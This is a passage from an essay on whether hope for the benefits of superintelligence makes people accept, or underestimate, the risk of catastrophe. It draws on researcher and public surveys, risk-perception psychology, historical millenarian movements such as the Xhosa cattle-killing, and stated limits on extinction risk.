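The strongest patterns in the survey involved how soon people wanted artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who wanted it soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn AI off, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. People who trust the off switch have less reason to wait, but wishful thinking may also make it easier for people who long for what AI could do to trust the off switch. None of the nine statements Field asked people to rate was about the size of the benefits, so we can't use the survey to distinguish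 between these explanations.

### How fast should AI go?

In 2023, AI Impacts asked 675 of the AI researchers it surveyed which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. They were almost evenly divided.

| Preferred pace | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
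| Much faster | 16% |

Researchers answered on the assumption that any change in the speed of AI progress would affect all projects equally, so nobody had to worry about a rival getting ahead. Even so, only 35% wanted slower progress. In answer to another question, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, so many must have wanted more safety work without wanting slower progress.

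Opinion seems to have become more cautious since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Favouring a slowdown differs slightly from feeling most optimistic about a slower pace, so we can't tell exactly how far opinion has moved.

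Most American adults also think that AI is moving too fast or should slow down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of adults held this view.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which opens with the hope that AI could help create "a dramatically better future" but warns that AI development could outrun people's ability to control it. The statement asks the American government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development, but it does not call for an immediate slowdown. The signers are not a random sample of employees at these companies.

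There is less recent evidence about the probabilities themselves. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" after the 2023 paper appeared in a journal in October 2025. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark for 241 AI models' answers to the extinction question. Those models learned from human writing, so their answers are not independent evidence of the danger.

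The question about pace comes closest to measuring acceptable risk, but researchers can give the same answer for different reasons. Those who want slower progress may think the danger is large, find even a small danger unacceptable, or expect a few more years of research to make AI safer. Those who want faster progress may see little danger or be willing to accept a lot of it. To distinguish these reasons, surveyors would have to ask each researcher both how likely they think a catastrophe is and the highest probability they would accept.

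## Do people accept more risk when they expect more benefit?

No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers both how much good they expect from AI and what risk of catastrophe they would accept. Engineers and psychologists have studied the trade-off between risk and benefit for other technologies since the 1960s. Most people say they would tolerate more danger from something more useful. They also tend to judge useful things as less dangerous, so they can end up taking a larger risk than they meant to.

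### Inferring acceptable risk from accidents

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from records of accidental deaths. He assumed that society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its dangers by trial and error. If so, the death rates people live with show how much danger they will accept.

Starr compared the benefits and death rates of activities such as driving, flying and mining. He concluded that the risk people accept rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, so they accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from a voluntary activity, such as skiing, as from an involuntary hazard with the same benefit, such as food preservatives.

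The third-power rule cannot hold for very large benefits. If people would accept a 0.1% chance of death for some benefit, the rule implies that they would accept certain death for a benefit ten times as large. Expected utility theory implies a slower increase for small risks, with the acceptable risk roughly doubling when the benefit doubles.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and found little support for his claim that accepted risk rises with about the cube of the benefit. Part of his evidence was that miners' accident rates rose with about the cube of their wages. Miners would earn something even if their work were safe, so Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as the going rate for the basic job. The remaining pay rose roughly in line with the risk. Two other researchers had already added more kinds of mine and more American states to the data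 and found no clear relationship.

In Starr's data on voluntary activities, accepted risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit, so doubling the benefit multiplied the accepted risk by about 3.5. For involuntary activities, the best fit was about the sixth power, so a doubling multiplied accepted risk by about 64. However, that curve was fitted to only three activities (cars, airlines and electricity). The two curves crossed, so the data could not support a fixed ratio of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risks.

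Starr's results depended heavily on how he valued the benefits. He put the value of electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much output America would lose without it. Otway and Cohen pointed out that the utilities' own output was only about $100 per person. They concluded that risk and benefit are clearly related, but probably not by a simple mathematical law.

More fundamentally, accident records measure how dangerous an activity was, not how dangerous people thought it was. Someone who took up smoking in 1930 had not accepted the risk of lung cancer, because almost nobody knew about it. People also take physical risks for prestige and other social reasons, as Otway and Cohen noted, so we can't assume the measured benefit persuaded them.

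Starr's approach is even less useful for existential risks. His argument relied on society correcting its mistakes, but a technology might have an excellent safety record until it caused extinction, and then nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

### Asking people directly

In 1978, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. The participants judged how risky each one was, how much benefit it brought and what level of risk would be acceptable.

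The current risks that participants perceived had little relationship to the benefits they perceived, and they thought most of these risks were too high. But the levels of risk they called acceptable rose with the benefits. They seem to have shared Starr's view that it is acceptable for a more useful technology to be more dangerous, but to have rejected his assumption that society had already found the right balance.

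*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports that later surveys had broadly similar results. The surveys also showed that, besides the size of the benefit, people care whether a danger is familiar, whether they can control it, whether scientists understand it, whether the people who face it also receive the benefit, and whether it could kill many people at once.

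Dread was especially important. The more a hazard frightened people, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. For example, nuclear power often feels more dangerous than cars, even though cars kill far more people.

Superintelligence would probably rate poorly on most of these factors, since it is unfamiliar, poorly understood, hard to control and potentially catastrophic. Estimates based on the relationship between risk and benefit for cars and vaccines could therefore overstate how much danger the public would accept from AI, even for an enormous benefit.

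Averages also hide differences in how people think about risks and benefits. Slovic and colleagues describe research that sorted people into four groups. One group paid attention mainly to benefits and another mainly to risks. A "trade-off" group saw some activities as both very beneficial and very risky, and others as neither. A "polarized" group thought that beneficial activities were safe and that dangerous ones had little benefit.

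This difference could matter a great deal among AI developers. A trade-off thinker who expects AI to end disease can decide that a 10% risk of catastrophe is worth taking. A polarized thinker with the same hopes may never face that decision, because their hopes make the risk look small to them.

### How a benefit can make a danger look smaller

When psychologists ask about a range of technologies, most people judge the more beneficial ones to be less dangerous. If anything, we would expect beneficial technologies to be more dangerous than useless ones, because people will put up with a dangerous technology if it is useful enough, but they usually ban or abandon one that is both dangerous and useless.

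In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked a technology tended to judge its benefits to be high and its risks low, while those who disliked it did the opposite. People base both judgments on their overall feeling about the technology instead of weighing risk and benefit separately, which psychologists now call the affect heuristic.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). They expected people to rely more on their feelings when they had less time to think. They asked 54 Australian psychology students to rate the risk and benefit of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and mobile phones. Half the students had about five seconds for each rating, after which the computer beeped until they answered.

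Under time pressure, students who thought an item was more beneficial also tended to think it was less risky. The average correlation was −0.37, compared with −0.12 without a time limit. The difference was largest for alcoholic drinks, where the correlation was −0.71 with the time limit and slightly positive without it. When the researchers instead compared each student's ratings of different items, time pressure made a smaller difference that could have been due to chance.

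A correlation can't show that a benefit makes a danger look smaller, so the second experiment changed what people knew about the benefit. First, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each one and gave their ratings again. One text described nuclear power as an almost unlimited source of electricity that needed no imported oil, and did not mention accidents.

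Praise for a technology's benefits generally lowered students' ratings of its risk. Information about risk also changed how they rated benefits. After reading about nuclear power's good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.5 to 6.6 out of 10 and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.3 to 6.0, although the text didn't mention benefits.

Many students did not respond in this way. The texts changed the judgment they were meant to change only half the time. When they did, the other judgment moved in the predicted direction in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. The affect heuristic is therefore a tendency that we can't rely on to predict what any particular person will think.

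*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in Britain and the United States. The table shows how much each text shifted the judgment it did not discuss, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| What people read | Average change in the other judgment |
|---|---|
| The benefit is high | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk hardly changed (it fell by 0.14) |
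| The risk is high | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit rose by 0.74 |

Three of the four results match the original theory. In the fourth, people did not see a technology as more dangerous after learning that it had little benefit. Efendic and colleagues suggest that bad news about benefits may not arouse much feeling, or that people may know that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous. If hopes for AI work the same way, exciting promises could make developers less worried, but disappointment would not make them worried again.

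These experiments show that information about benefits can change how people judge risks, but they don't prove that feelings are the reason. Efendic and colleagues note that people may take "beneficial" to mean good and "risky" to mean bad. For AI policy, the explanation matters less than the result, since either mechanism could lead a hopeful person to underestimate a danger.

### Running a risk without accepting it

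Suppose a developer thinks successful AI would be worth 10, the status quo is worth 6 and catastrophe is worth 0. She would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 40%. The evidence indicates a risk of 50%, so she holds back.

She then hears a moving talk about curing disease and decides that success would be worth 11. The highest risk she would accept rises to about 45%, but she still wouldn't go ahead because she estimates the risk at 50%. The talk also makes AI feel safer to her, and her estimate falls to 42%, so she goes ahead.

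This developer is running a 50% risk, though she would never knowingly accept more than 45%. She has counted the same benefit twice, first as a larger reward and then as if it were evidence of safety. She could deny being reckless in good faith, because she believes the risk is within her limit.

We can't tell from the experiments whether an effect this large is realistic. A fall of 0.62 on a ten-point scale can't be converted exactly into percentage points, and a person could lower their rating from 7 to 6 without changing their estimate of the number of deaths. Most participants also thought about familiar technologies for a few seconds or minutes, while many AI researchers have thought about AI for years.

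Expertise might offer some protection against letting feelings influence risk estimates. Slovic and colleagues report that experts' judgments of risk closely follow the number of people a hazard kills each year, while other people's judgments also reflect things like dread and the threat to future generations. But there are no annual death figures for superintelligence, so an AI researcher has to rely largely on arguments and intuition, which leaves more room for feelings.

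Experts may see both good and bad in the same technology rather than judging it as one or the other. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) cites a survey of 305 technology developers, business leaders, academics and other experts about the changes they expected by 2035. The largest group, 42%, were equally excited and concerned, while 37% were more concerned than excited and 18% were more excited than concerned. Someone who relied entirely on one overall feeling would probably not be both very excited and very concerned, though people who felt little of either could also have answered "equally".

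Experts also seem no less worried about AI than other people are. Mandel found that college graduates put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, close to the AI experts' 3%. With nuclear disasters, the public has usually been more fearful than experts.

### When a better future makes people more cautious

Expecting a wonderful future does not always make a gamble more attractive. It can also make people more afraid of losing that future.

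Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied how 2,507 people in Britain and the United States think about extinction. They asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranks these in the same order, so the interesting question is whether the difference is greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that the second difference is much greater, because extinction also destroys humanity's entire future.

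Most participants thought people should prevent extinction, but only about a quarter agreed with Parfit that it would be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that left some survivors. The others seem to have been thinking mainly about the people who would die. More participants agreed with Parfit when the question was about an animal species instead of humans.

The answers changed sharply when the researchers told participants that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future far better than today. About three-quarters then found extinction uniquely bad.

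A greater benefit made people care more about avoiding catastrophe. This only appears to contradict what Starr and Fischhoff found, because nobody in the study had to take a risk to get the good future. Humanity would reach it if it survived, so only catastrophe could prevent that.

The same difference appears in the break-even calculation. With the status quo worth 6, raising the value of success from 10 to 20 lifts the break-even probability from 40% to 70%. But if people come to believe that humanity would eventually reach a future worth 9 even without superintelligence, then holding back is also worth 9, and with success worth 10, the break-even probability falls to 10%.

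Two people can therefore hope for the same utopia and draw opposite conclusions about AI. Someone who thinks only superintelligence can bring it about may see it as a reason to take risks, while someone who thinks humanity will get there anyway if it avoids disaster may see it as a reason to be careful. If a survey covers only how good AI could make the future, its results can't distinguish between these views.

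Schubert and colleagues asked people how bad extinction would be, not what chance of it they would accept. But their result suggests that the public's tolerance for the risk could depend heavily on whether people are thinking about the long-term future when they answer.

### Limits that people have stated

A few scientists have named a maximum acceptable risk of human extinction. The best-known figure comes from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1942, some of its physicists worried that an atomic explosion might set off a fusion reaction in the atmosphere and burn up the planet. Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. By her account, the calculated chance was slightly lower.

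Compton's limit was the most risk he would accept, but readers can easily mistake it for an estimate of the danger, as they did with Aaronson's Faust parameter. The physicist Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, later insisted that the calculations had never produced a probability of ignition, because they showed that it was impossible.

Compton set his limit on the risk of ending humanity at three in a million, even though he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. If that were his break-even probability, keeping Germany from building it first would have been worth only about one part in 330,000 of everything humanity already had. Compton cannot have thought that a Nazi victory mattered so little. He wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, so he must have either considered extinction categorically worse than any other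 outcome or been thinking of future generations.

Physicists returned to the subject around 2000, shortly before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Some people feared it could create an exotic form of matter that would consume the Earth. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions in space for billions of years with no sign of disaster. One team used this to calculate that the chance of catastrophe was below one in 50 million, and suggested that this was reassuring.

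The physicist Adrian Kent replied that it was nowhere near reassuring enough. With six billion people alive, a one in 50 million chance of killing everyone means 120 deaths on average, and few laboratories would get permission for an experiment expected to kill 120 people. Kent calculated that the risk from a collider would have to stay below about one in ten billion a year to match the standards governments already applied to radiation. He thought there was a respectable case for a much lower limit if future generations also counted.

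The two sides were partly talking about different things. The one in 50 million figure was an upper bound from the cosmic-ray evidence, and physicists had separate theoretical reasons for thinking the true risk was zero or very close to it. But if there is even a one in 10,000 chance that a safety argument contains a mistake, nobody can use that argument alone to show that the risk is below one in ten billion.

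This is a bigger problem for AI, where theory is much less settled than in particle physics. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) proposed a limit of 0.001% per century, or one in 100,000. That is 1,000 times Kent's limit over the same period, yet no existing safety argument for superintelligence could come close to meeting it.

| Source of the limit | Highest acceptable risk of catastrophe | What the risk was for |
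|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | 20,000 in a million, once | Answers to humanity's greatest questions |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 10 in a million per century | No particular benefit |
| Compton, as Buck reported | 3 in a million, once | The first atomic bomb |
| Kent | 0.01 in a million per century | Experiments in particle physics |

The largest limit in the table is two million times the smallest, and the size of the benefit can't explain the order of the limits. Compton would have accepted far less risk to avoid losing a world war than Aaronson would accept to learn the answers to great questions. Either they differed greatly in how they valued these benefits, or they were thinking about risk in different ways. Aaronson offered his number as a personal confession, whereas Compton was responsible for deciding whether a project should continue.

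These views also come from a handful of people who chose to discuss the subject, so they are weak evidence of what most scientists would accept. The median AI researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 5%, which is 5,000 times the limit that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed and two and a half times Aaronson's. A researcher who shared the median estimate and accepted any of these limits would have to conclude that the work was too dangerous.

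### Are people who take risks keener on AI?

*Support for AI Development* (2026), by the sociologist Jason Jones, draws on a survey of 11 new American adults every day since April 2024. (Jones is not the economist whose models appeared earlier.) Respondents say how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" and rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 (not at all willing) to 10 (very willing).

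By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had taken part. Each extra point of willingness to take risks was associated with 0.203 points more support for AI development, on a scale from −3 to +3. The 95% confidence interval is 0.189 to 0.218, so the link is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The association between risk-taking and support is also fairly large. Average support differs by about 0.8 between people who score 3 for risk-taking and people who score 7. By comparison, average support among all respondents fell by about 0.5 over the two years of the survey, from 0.99 in the first month to 0.46 in the last.

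One explanation is that bold people accept more risk and so support AI despite its dangers. This would fit the economist Charles Jones's suspicion that the entrepreneurs designing AI tolerate more risk than most people. But bold people might instead see less danger in AI or expect to gain more from it. Some other characteristic could also explain both answers. Men, for example, supported AI more than women did and may be more willing to call themselves risk-takers. People who thought most others could be trusted were also more supportive.

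The survey has no questions about how likely respondents think a catastrophe is, what chance of one they would accept, or how much good they expect AI to do. A person who is "very willing to take risks" might be thinking about changing jobs or going rock climbing, and could still refuse to put other people at risk.

### How researchers could find out

In the simplest experiment, researchers would promise different benefits to different groups and then ask everyone about the risk. This is a problem for AI because a larger benefit usually implies a more powerful system. People who read about a cure for ageing might give a higher estimate of the danger only because they think an AI clever enough to cure ageing would be harder to control.

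An experimenter could avoid this by changing the benefit without changing the AI. Suppose two groups read about the same system, which does the work of a million excellent scientists, and the same evidence about its safety. One group reads that the biology of ageing is simple, so the system could give people centuries of healthy life. The other reads that ageing has so many separate causes that even perfect research could add only a few years. A third group reads about a much more capable system that could also add only a few years.

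The table shows what each explanation predicts compared with the group that has the ordinary system and the small benefit.

| Explanation | Same AI, larger benefit | More powerful AI, same benefit |
|---|---|---|
| People accept more risk for a larger reward | Acceptable risk rises | No change |
| Hope makes the danger look smaller | Estimated risk falls | No change |
| Belief in AI's power raises both hope and fear | No change | Estimated risk rises |

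More than one of these changes could happen at once, and their sizes would show which mattered most. If the larger benefit raised acceptable risk by 20 percentage points and lowered estimated risk by one point, most of the effect would come from people knowingly accepting more risk in exchange for more benefit, whereas if the sizes were reversed, most of it would come from misjudging the danger.

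Participants should know whether the alternative is to abandon the technology or to wait ten years for a safer version, because the acceptable risk can be very different in the two cases in Bostrom's models. They should also say how good they expect the future to be without the technology. Otherwise the experimenter could not tell whether a hopeful participant saw AI as the only route to a better world.

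People find it hard to come up with a very small probability unprompted, so it would be better to offer them a series of choices. Participants could say whether they would go ahead at a risk of one in a million, then one in 10,000, then 1%, then 10%, and so on. The point at which they refuse gives their acceptable risk. Half of them should answer these questions before estimating the actual danger and half afterwards, because someone who works at an AI company and has just put the danger at 10% may feel obliged to accept at least 10%.

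Finding enough participants need not be a serious obstacle. Efendic and colleagues calculated that they needed 147 people in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting a fairly small change between answers before and after reading. Three groups would require 441 researchers. Field's survey had only 111, but AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 and already gives random groups different versions of its questions.

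Even a well-designed experiment would measure only the effect of reading a few paragraphs. Some AI researchers have hoped for decades that machines will end death and scarcity, and they work alongside people who share that hope. It could affect their tolerance for risk much more than a ten-minute survey could, or less, because they have had so long to think about the dangers.

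## Does expecting a transformed world change how people treat danger?

Psychologists can't instill a lifelong hope in a ten-minute experiment, but many people in history have held such hopes. Some spent years expecting a new world and gave up their savings, homes or even food because of it.

Scholars call this kind of hope millenarian belief, after the thousand years that Christ will reign on earth according to the Book of Revelation. *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (Cohn, 1957), a history of medieval movements, defines the term more broadly. Millenarians expect a salvation that is collective (shared by the faithful), terrestrial (on earth, not in heaven), imminent (coming soon and suddenly), total (making life perfect, not merely better) and miraculous (brought about with supernatural help).

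Someone who expects superintelligence to end death and scarcity for everyone within ten years meets the first four conditions but not the fifth, miracles, because they expect engineers to bring this about. Without the miracles, millenarian belief is the expectation of an imminent, total and collective transformation of the world, often after a disaster. Cohn also applied the idea to secular politics. According to CDAMM's *Norman Cohn*, an entry in a dictionary of millenarian movements, he saw medieval fantasies of a purified world behind both Nazism and Soviet communism. Some historians disliked his psychoanalytic speculations about why people joined, and he later decided that psychoanalysis could not explain social phenomena.

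People who expect a transformed world can behave in opposite ways. Some of the 13th-century Franciscan Spirituals gave away great wealth and looked forward to an age of prayer and voluntary poverty. But in 1096, crowds of poor people sold their belongings to buy weapons and set off to capture Jerusalem, months before the knights of the First Crusade were ready. Cohn thinks most of them probably died on the way across Europe.

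### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In 1856, in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa, a teenager called Nongqawuse reported a message from two strangers who had given the names of men long dead. They said the whole Xhosa nation would rise from the dead if the living killed all their cattle and stopped planting. Healthy new cattle would come out of the ground, old people would be young again, and everyone would have all they needed.

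In *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, Peires (1987) estimates that about 85% of Xhosa men obeyed. Over 13 months they killed some 400,000 cattle and destroyed their grain. About 40,000 people starved to death, and at least as many left home to look for food.

The Xhosa were already losing their herds, which made the gamble look better to them than it does in hindsight. A lung disease that arrived by ship in 1853 had killed about 100,000 cattle, and one chief had lost 2,400 of his 2,500. A man who expects disease to kill his cow next month gives up little by killing it today. In the break-even formula, the status quo was now worth far less, so even a modest chance of success could justify a desperate act.

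Peires (1986), in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, compared the chiefdoms and found some support for this. Chief Anta, whose herds the disease never reached, refused to take part. Another chief, Feni, held out for almost a year, then began killing his cattle in April 1857 when they fell ill, although the prophecies had plainly failed by then. But desperation was not enough to make people kill their cattle if they didn't believe the prophecies. The Mfengu, neighbours who had sided with the British, lost up to 90% of their cattle or more, and almost none of them killed the rest.

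Wealth made a difference too. In one chiefdom, at least six of the 28 second-ranking councillors (21%) refused to kill their cattle, compared with 5% to 10% of the people there. The numbers are small, and some rich men sided with the believers because they owed their wealth to a chief. Still, we would expect people with more to lose to accept less risk.

Another historian, J. J. Klaas, argues that the Xhosa were also trying to stop the disease from spreading (eNCA reported his view in *Colonial narratives*). This would explain why they killed sick herds, but not why they destroyed their grain and left their fields unplanted.

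The first date Nongqawuse gave for the dead to rise was mid-August 1856. When nothing happened, the Xhosa king, Sarhili, said it was because people had sold their cattle instead of sacrificing them. Further dates passed in November, January, February and May. The believers blamed anyone who still had cattle, because they thought the new herds could not rise until all the old cattle were dead. They tried to kill the doubters' animals and destroy their gardens. In one chiefdom, seven of the ten leading councillors gave in. One of the king's councillors said he would kill his cattle because his chief had ordered it, not because he believed the prophets.

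The cattle-killing is therefore weak evidence that great hope makes people knowingly accept great danger. People who were certain that their cattle would come back did not think they were gambling, and those who killed theirs under threat did not choose freely. Hope seems mainly to have made the danger look small. An AI developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% is in a different position, because they have already admitted that the promise may fail.

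### What believers do when a prophecy fails

A believer who ignores every failed promise would probably ignore warnings too. For decades, the standard evidence that people ignore failed promises was *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants had secretly joined a small American group led by Dorothy Martin, who predicted a great flood in December 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Neither came. According to the book, the members then believed more fervently and started looking for converts.

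Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts. Some members had given up jobs for the prophecy. If they could persuade other people it was true, they would feel less foolish.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, found instead that Martin took back her prediction, the group broke up and the search for converts stopped. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, his evidence includes newspapers from the time, original notes from the study and what became of the members later. Kelly also accuses the researchers of inventing psychic messages and interfering in a child welfare investigation. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the story. So even if the book had described the members accurately, it would tell us little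 about what they would have done if the psychologists had left them alone.

Kelly became suspicious partly because later studies of other failed prophecies generally did not match Festinger's findings, according to the science blog Skeptophilia. One of these studies, from 1962, followed a Pentecostal group that expected a nuclear war and spent weeks in underground shelters. Most members kept their faith but did not try to convert anyone.

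The Debrief notes that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the theory of cognitive dissonance, and the theory never depended on this group alone. Martin also didn't give up prophecy for good. *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, Melton's article about what really happens to such groups, opens with a warning of floods and raging fires that Martin issued in 1985, more than 30 years after the saucers failed to come.

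The Xhosa believers did carry on through several failed prophecies, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on Festinger's work. But other believers give up, so we can't assume that AI developers with millenarian hopes would ignore evidence of danger.

### When no price is too high

Several thinkers have argued that the promise of a perfect society is dangerous in itself. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that people who disagree about what a perfect society would look like have no rational way to settle the matter, so planners set on building one will end up using force. He thought they would also tell people to put up with misery now for the sake of a distant goal. Popper preferred to fight definite evils, such as poverty and disease, with limited reforms. When a limited reform fails, people can see what went wrong and undo the reform.

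The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin put the argument more starkly in a 1994 speech, *A Message to the 21st Century*. He blamed the great massacres of the 20th century on one idea, that all human problems have a single solution. People who believe they can reach an ideal society must think that "no price can be too high to pay" for it. They will try to persuade anyone who resists, then use legal restraints, and then terror. Berlin's example was Lenin. He added that the ideal society never arrives, and that the idealists eventually forget their goal but continue the violence.

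In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker expressed this as a calculation. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. If a utopia would make everyone happy forever, its value is infinite, and killing a few million people to reach it can seem well worth it. Anyone who stands in its way would then seem infinitely evil. The Xhosa believers treated their neighbours in much this way, as the last obstacle to a world without hunger or death.

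This is expected utility without an upper limit. Suppose a plan will certainly cost people alive today an amount C, and has a probability q of producing a future worth V. The plan is worth carrying out if

q × V > C.

Suppose the present world is worth 6, as in the earlier examples. A plan that destroys all of it for a 1% chance of utopia is worth carrying out if utopia is worth more than 600. If V has no upper limit, then for any cost and any probability above zero, some utopia is good enough to justify the plan. If V can never exceed 10, a 1% chance of utopia cannot justify a cost above 0.1.

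Another reason to expect a ceiling, besides the diminishing value of wealth, is that no society can have every good thing in full, however rich or clever it becomes. Berlin doubted that any society could be perfect, because people want liberty, equality, justice, mercy and security, and these conflict. Complete freedom lets the strong exploit the weak, and enforced equality takes freedom from the gifted.

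Berlin's point is a good reply to promises of a perfect world, but a much weaker one to the promise of a cure for cancer, which people with very different values would welcome. People would still argue about liberty and equality in a world without disease, but that world could be far better than this one.

Berlin's tyrants sacrificed living people to reach paradise, but a developer who risks extinction also risks destroying the paradise. A larger prize therefore makes safety more valuable too, as in Jones's spending model, and is a reason to hurry only if people think they will lose the prize by waiting.

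Berlin convincingly explains how utopian reasoning can end in slaughter, but he gives no evidence of how often it does. He told his audience that he was not a historian, and he chose his examples from revolutionaries who took power and killed millions. To estimate how often utopian hopes lead to violence, we would also have to count the people who had such hopes and hurt nobody, like the Franciscan Spirituals.

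### Surveys about the end of the world

Psychologists have recently started to measure these beliefs. Matthew Billet, Cindel White and colleagues ran six pilot studies of 2,079 people in Canada and the United States. They then surveyed 1,409 American adults, publishing their analysis plan in advance. The respondents were Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026) reports the results.

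Almost a third of them (28.9%) agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Billet told DW, for *American apocalypse* (2026), that some people take "the end" to mean human extinction, while others expect civilisation to collapse or to change into something better.

Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people thought the end of the world was near. Billet and his colleagues also asked who would cause it, whether the respondent could influence it and whether it would be good. Each respondent then read about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random. They rated its severity and how far they could tolerate its harmful effects, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. The extreme actions were spending 10% of America's output on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government (Felton, 2026, *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The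 World Will End*).

The table shows the main patterns from Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026) and StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026).

| Belief about the end of the world | How people who held it more strongly responded to global risks |
|---|---|
| It is near | Saw them as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Saw them as more severe |
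| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Gave less support to extreme action |
| I can influence it | Tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |
| It will be good | Tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |

Together, these beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate.

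So people who believe the end is near worry more and want more action, while those who leave the matter to God are less willing to support drastic measures. *Belief in Divine (Versus Human) Control of Earth Affects Perceived Threat* (2024) uses a national survey of 5,321 people to argue something similar about climate change, that those who think God would not let humans destroy the Earth feel less responsible for the climate and less worried about it.

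The last row of the table is the closest to the question about AI because it links a hopeful view of the future to tolerance for risk. In Billet's account, people can bear threats that distress others if they believe their own actions matter and a utopia will follow. Many people who work on superintelligence could describe themselves the same way.

But the comparison with AI is seriously flawed, because a Christian who welcomes the end of the world expects the disaster to lead to paradise, while an AI disaster would happen instead of the paradise a developer hopes for. The Christian doesn't have to trade one against the other, so we can infer little about developers' tolerance for disaster from the Christian's. A closer match would be a developer who expects AI to cause years of unemployment and turmoil before it brings abundance.

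The researchers could not explain why people who thought the end would be good also supported extreme action, such as martial law or revolution, to prevent global threats. Religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories did not account for it. Perhaps some of these people like upheaval, which such action would also bring. If so, their tolerance for risk may have little to do with hope for a good end.

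The survey can't show that these beliefs cause anything, and a respondent who tolerates "risk" has not agreed to any particular probability of extinction. Only about 280 people answered questions about technology, a category that included both AI and disinformation.

The Xhosa who killed their last cow plainly believed the prophecy, but people can also say in a survey that they expect the end of the world without really believing it. In an Ipsos poll from May 2012, one person in seven around the world said that the end was near, and 8% expected it that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) points out that few of them seem to have taken out large loans that they would never have to repay, and concludes that most did not really believe the end was coming.

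### Is belief in superintelligence a religion?

The people in these studies were 19th-century cattle farmers, a flying-saucer group, revolutionaries and members of the American public. None were chosen because they work on AI. Other scholars have looked for millenarian belief among technologists.

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced a line from medieval monks, who hoped the useful arts would help restore humanity to its perfection before the Fall, to the builders of nuclear weapons, spacecraft and AI. His evidence was what inventors and engineers had written about their aims. Noble thought dreams of escaping the body and the Earth had led them to neglect ordinary human needs.

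Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, read popular books by researchers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil for *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He also visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec worked. Geraci found the main elements of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses in the books. The researchers felt trapped in weak, mortal bodies and expected a new world in which minds would live on in better bodies. He also suggested that such promises help researchers win prestige and funding, which gives them a reason to make the promises whether or not they believe them.

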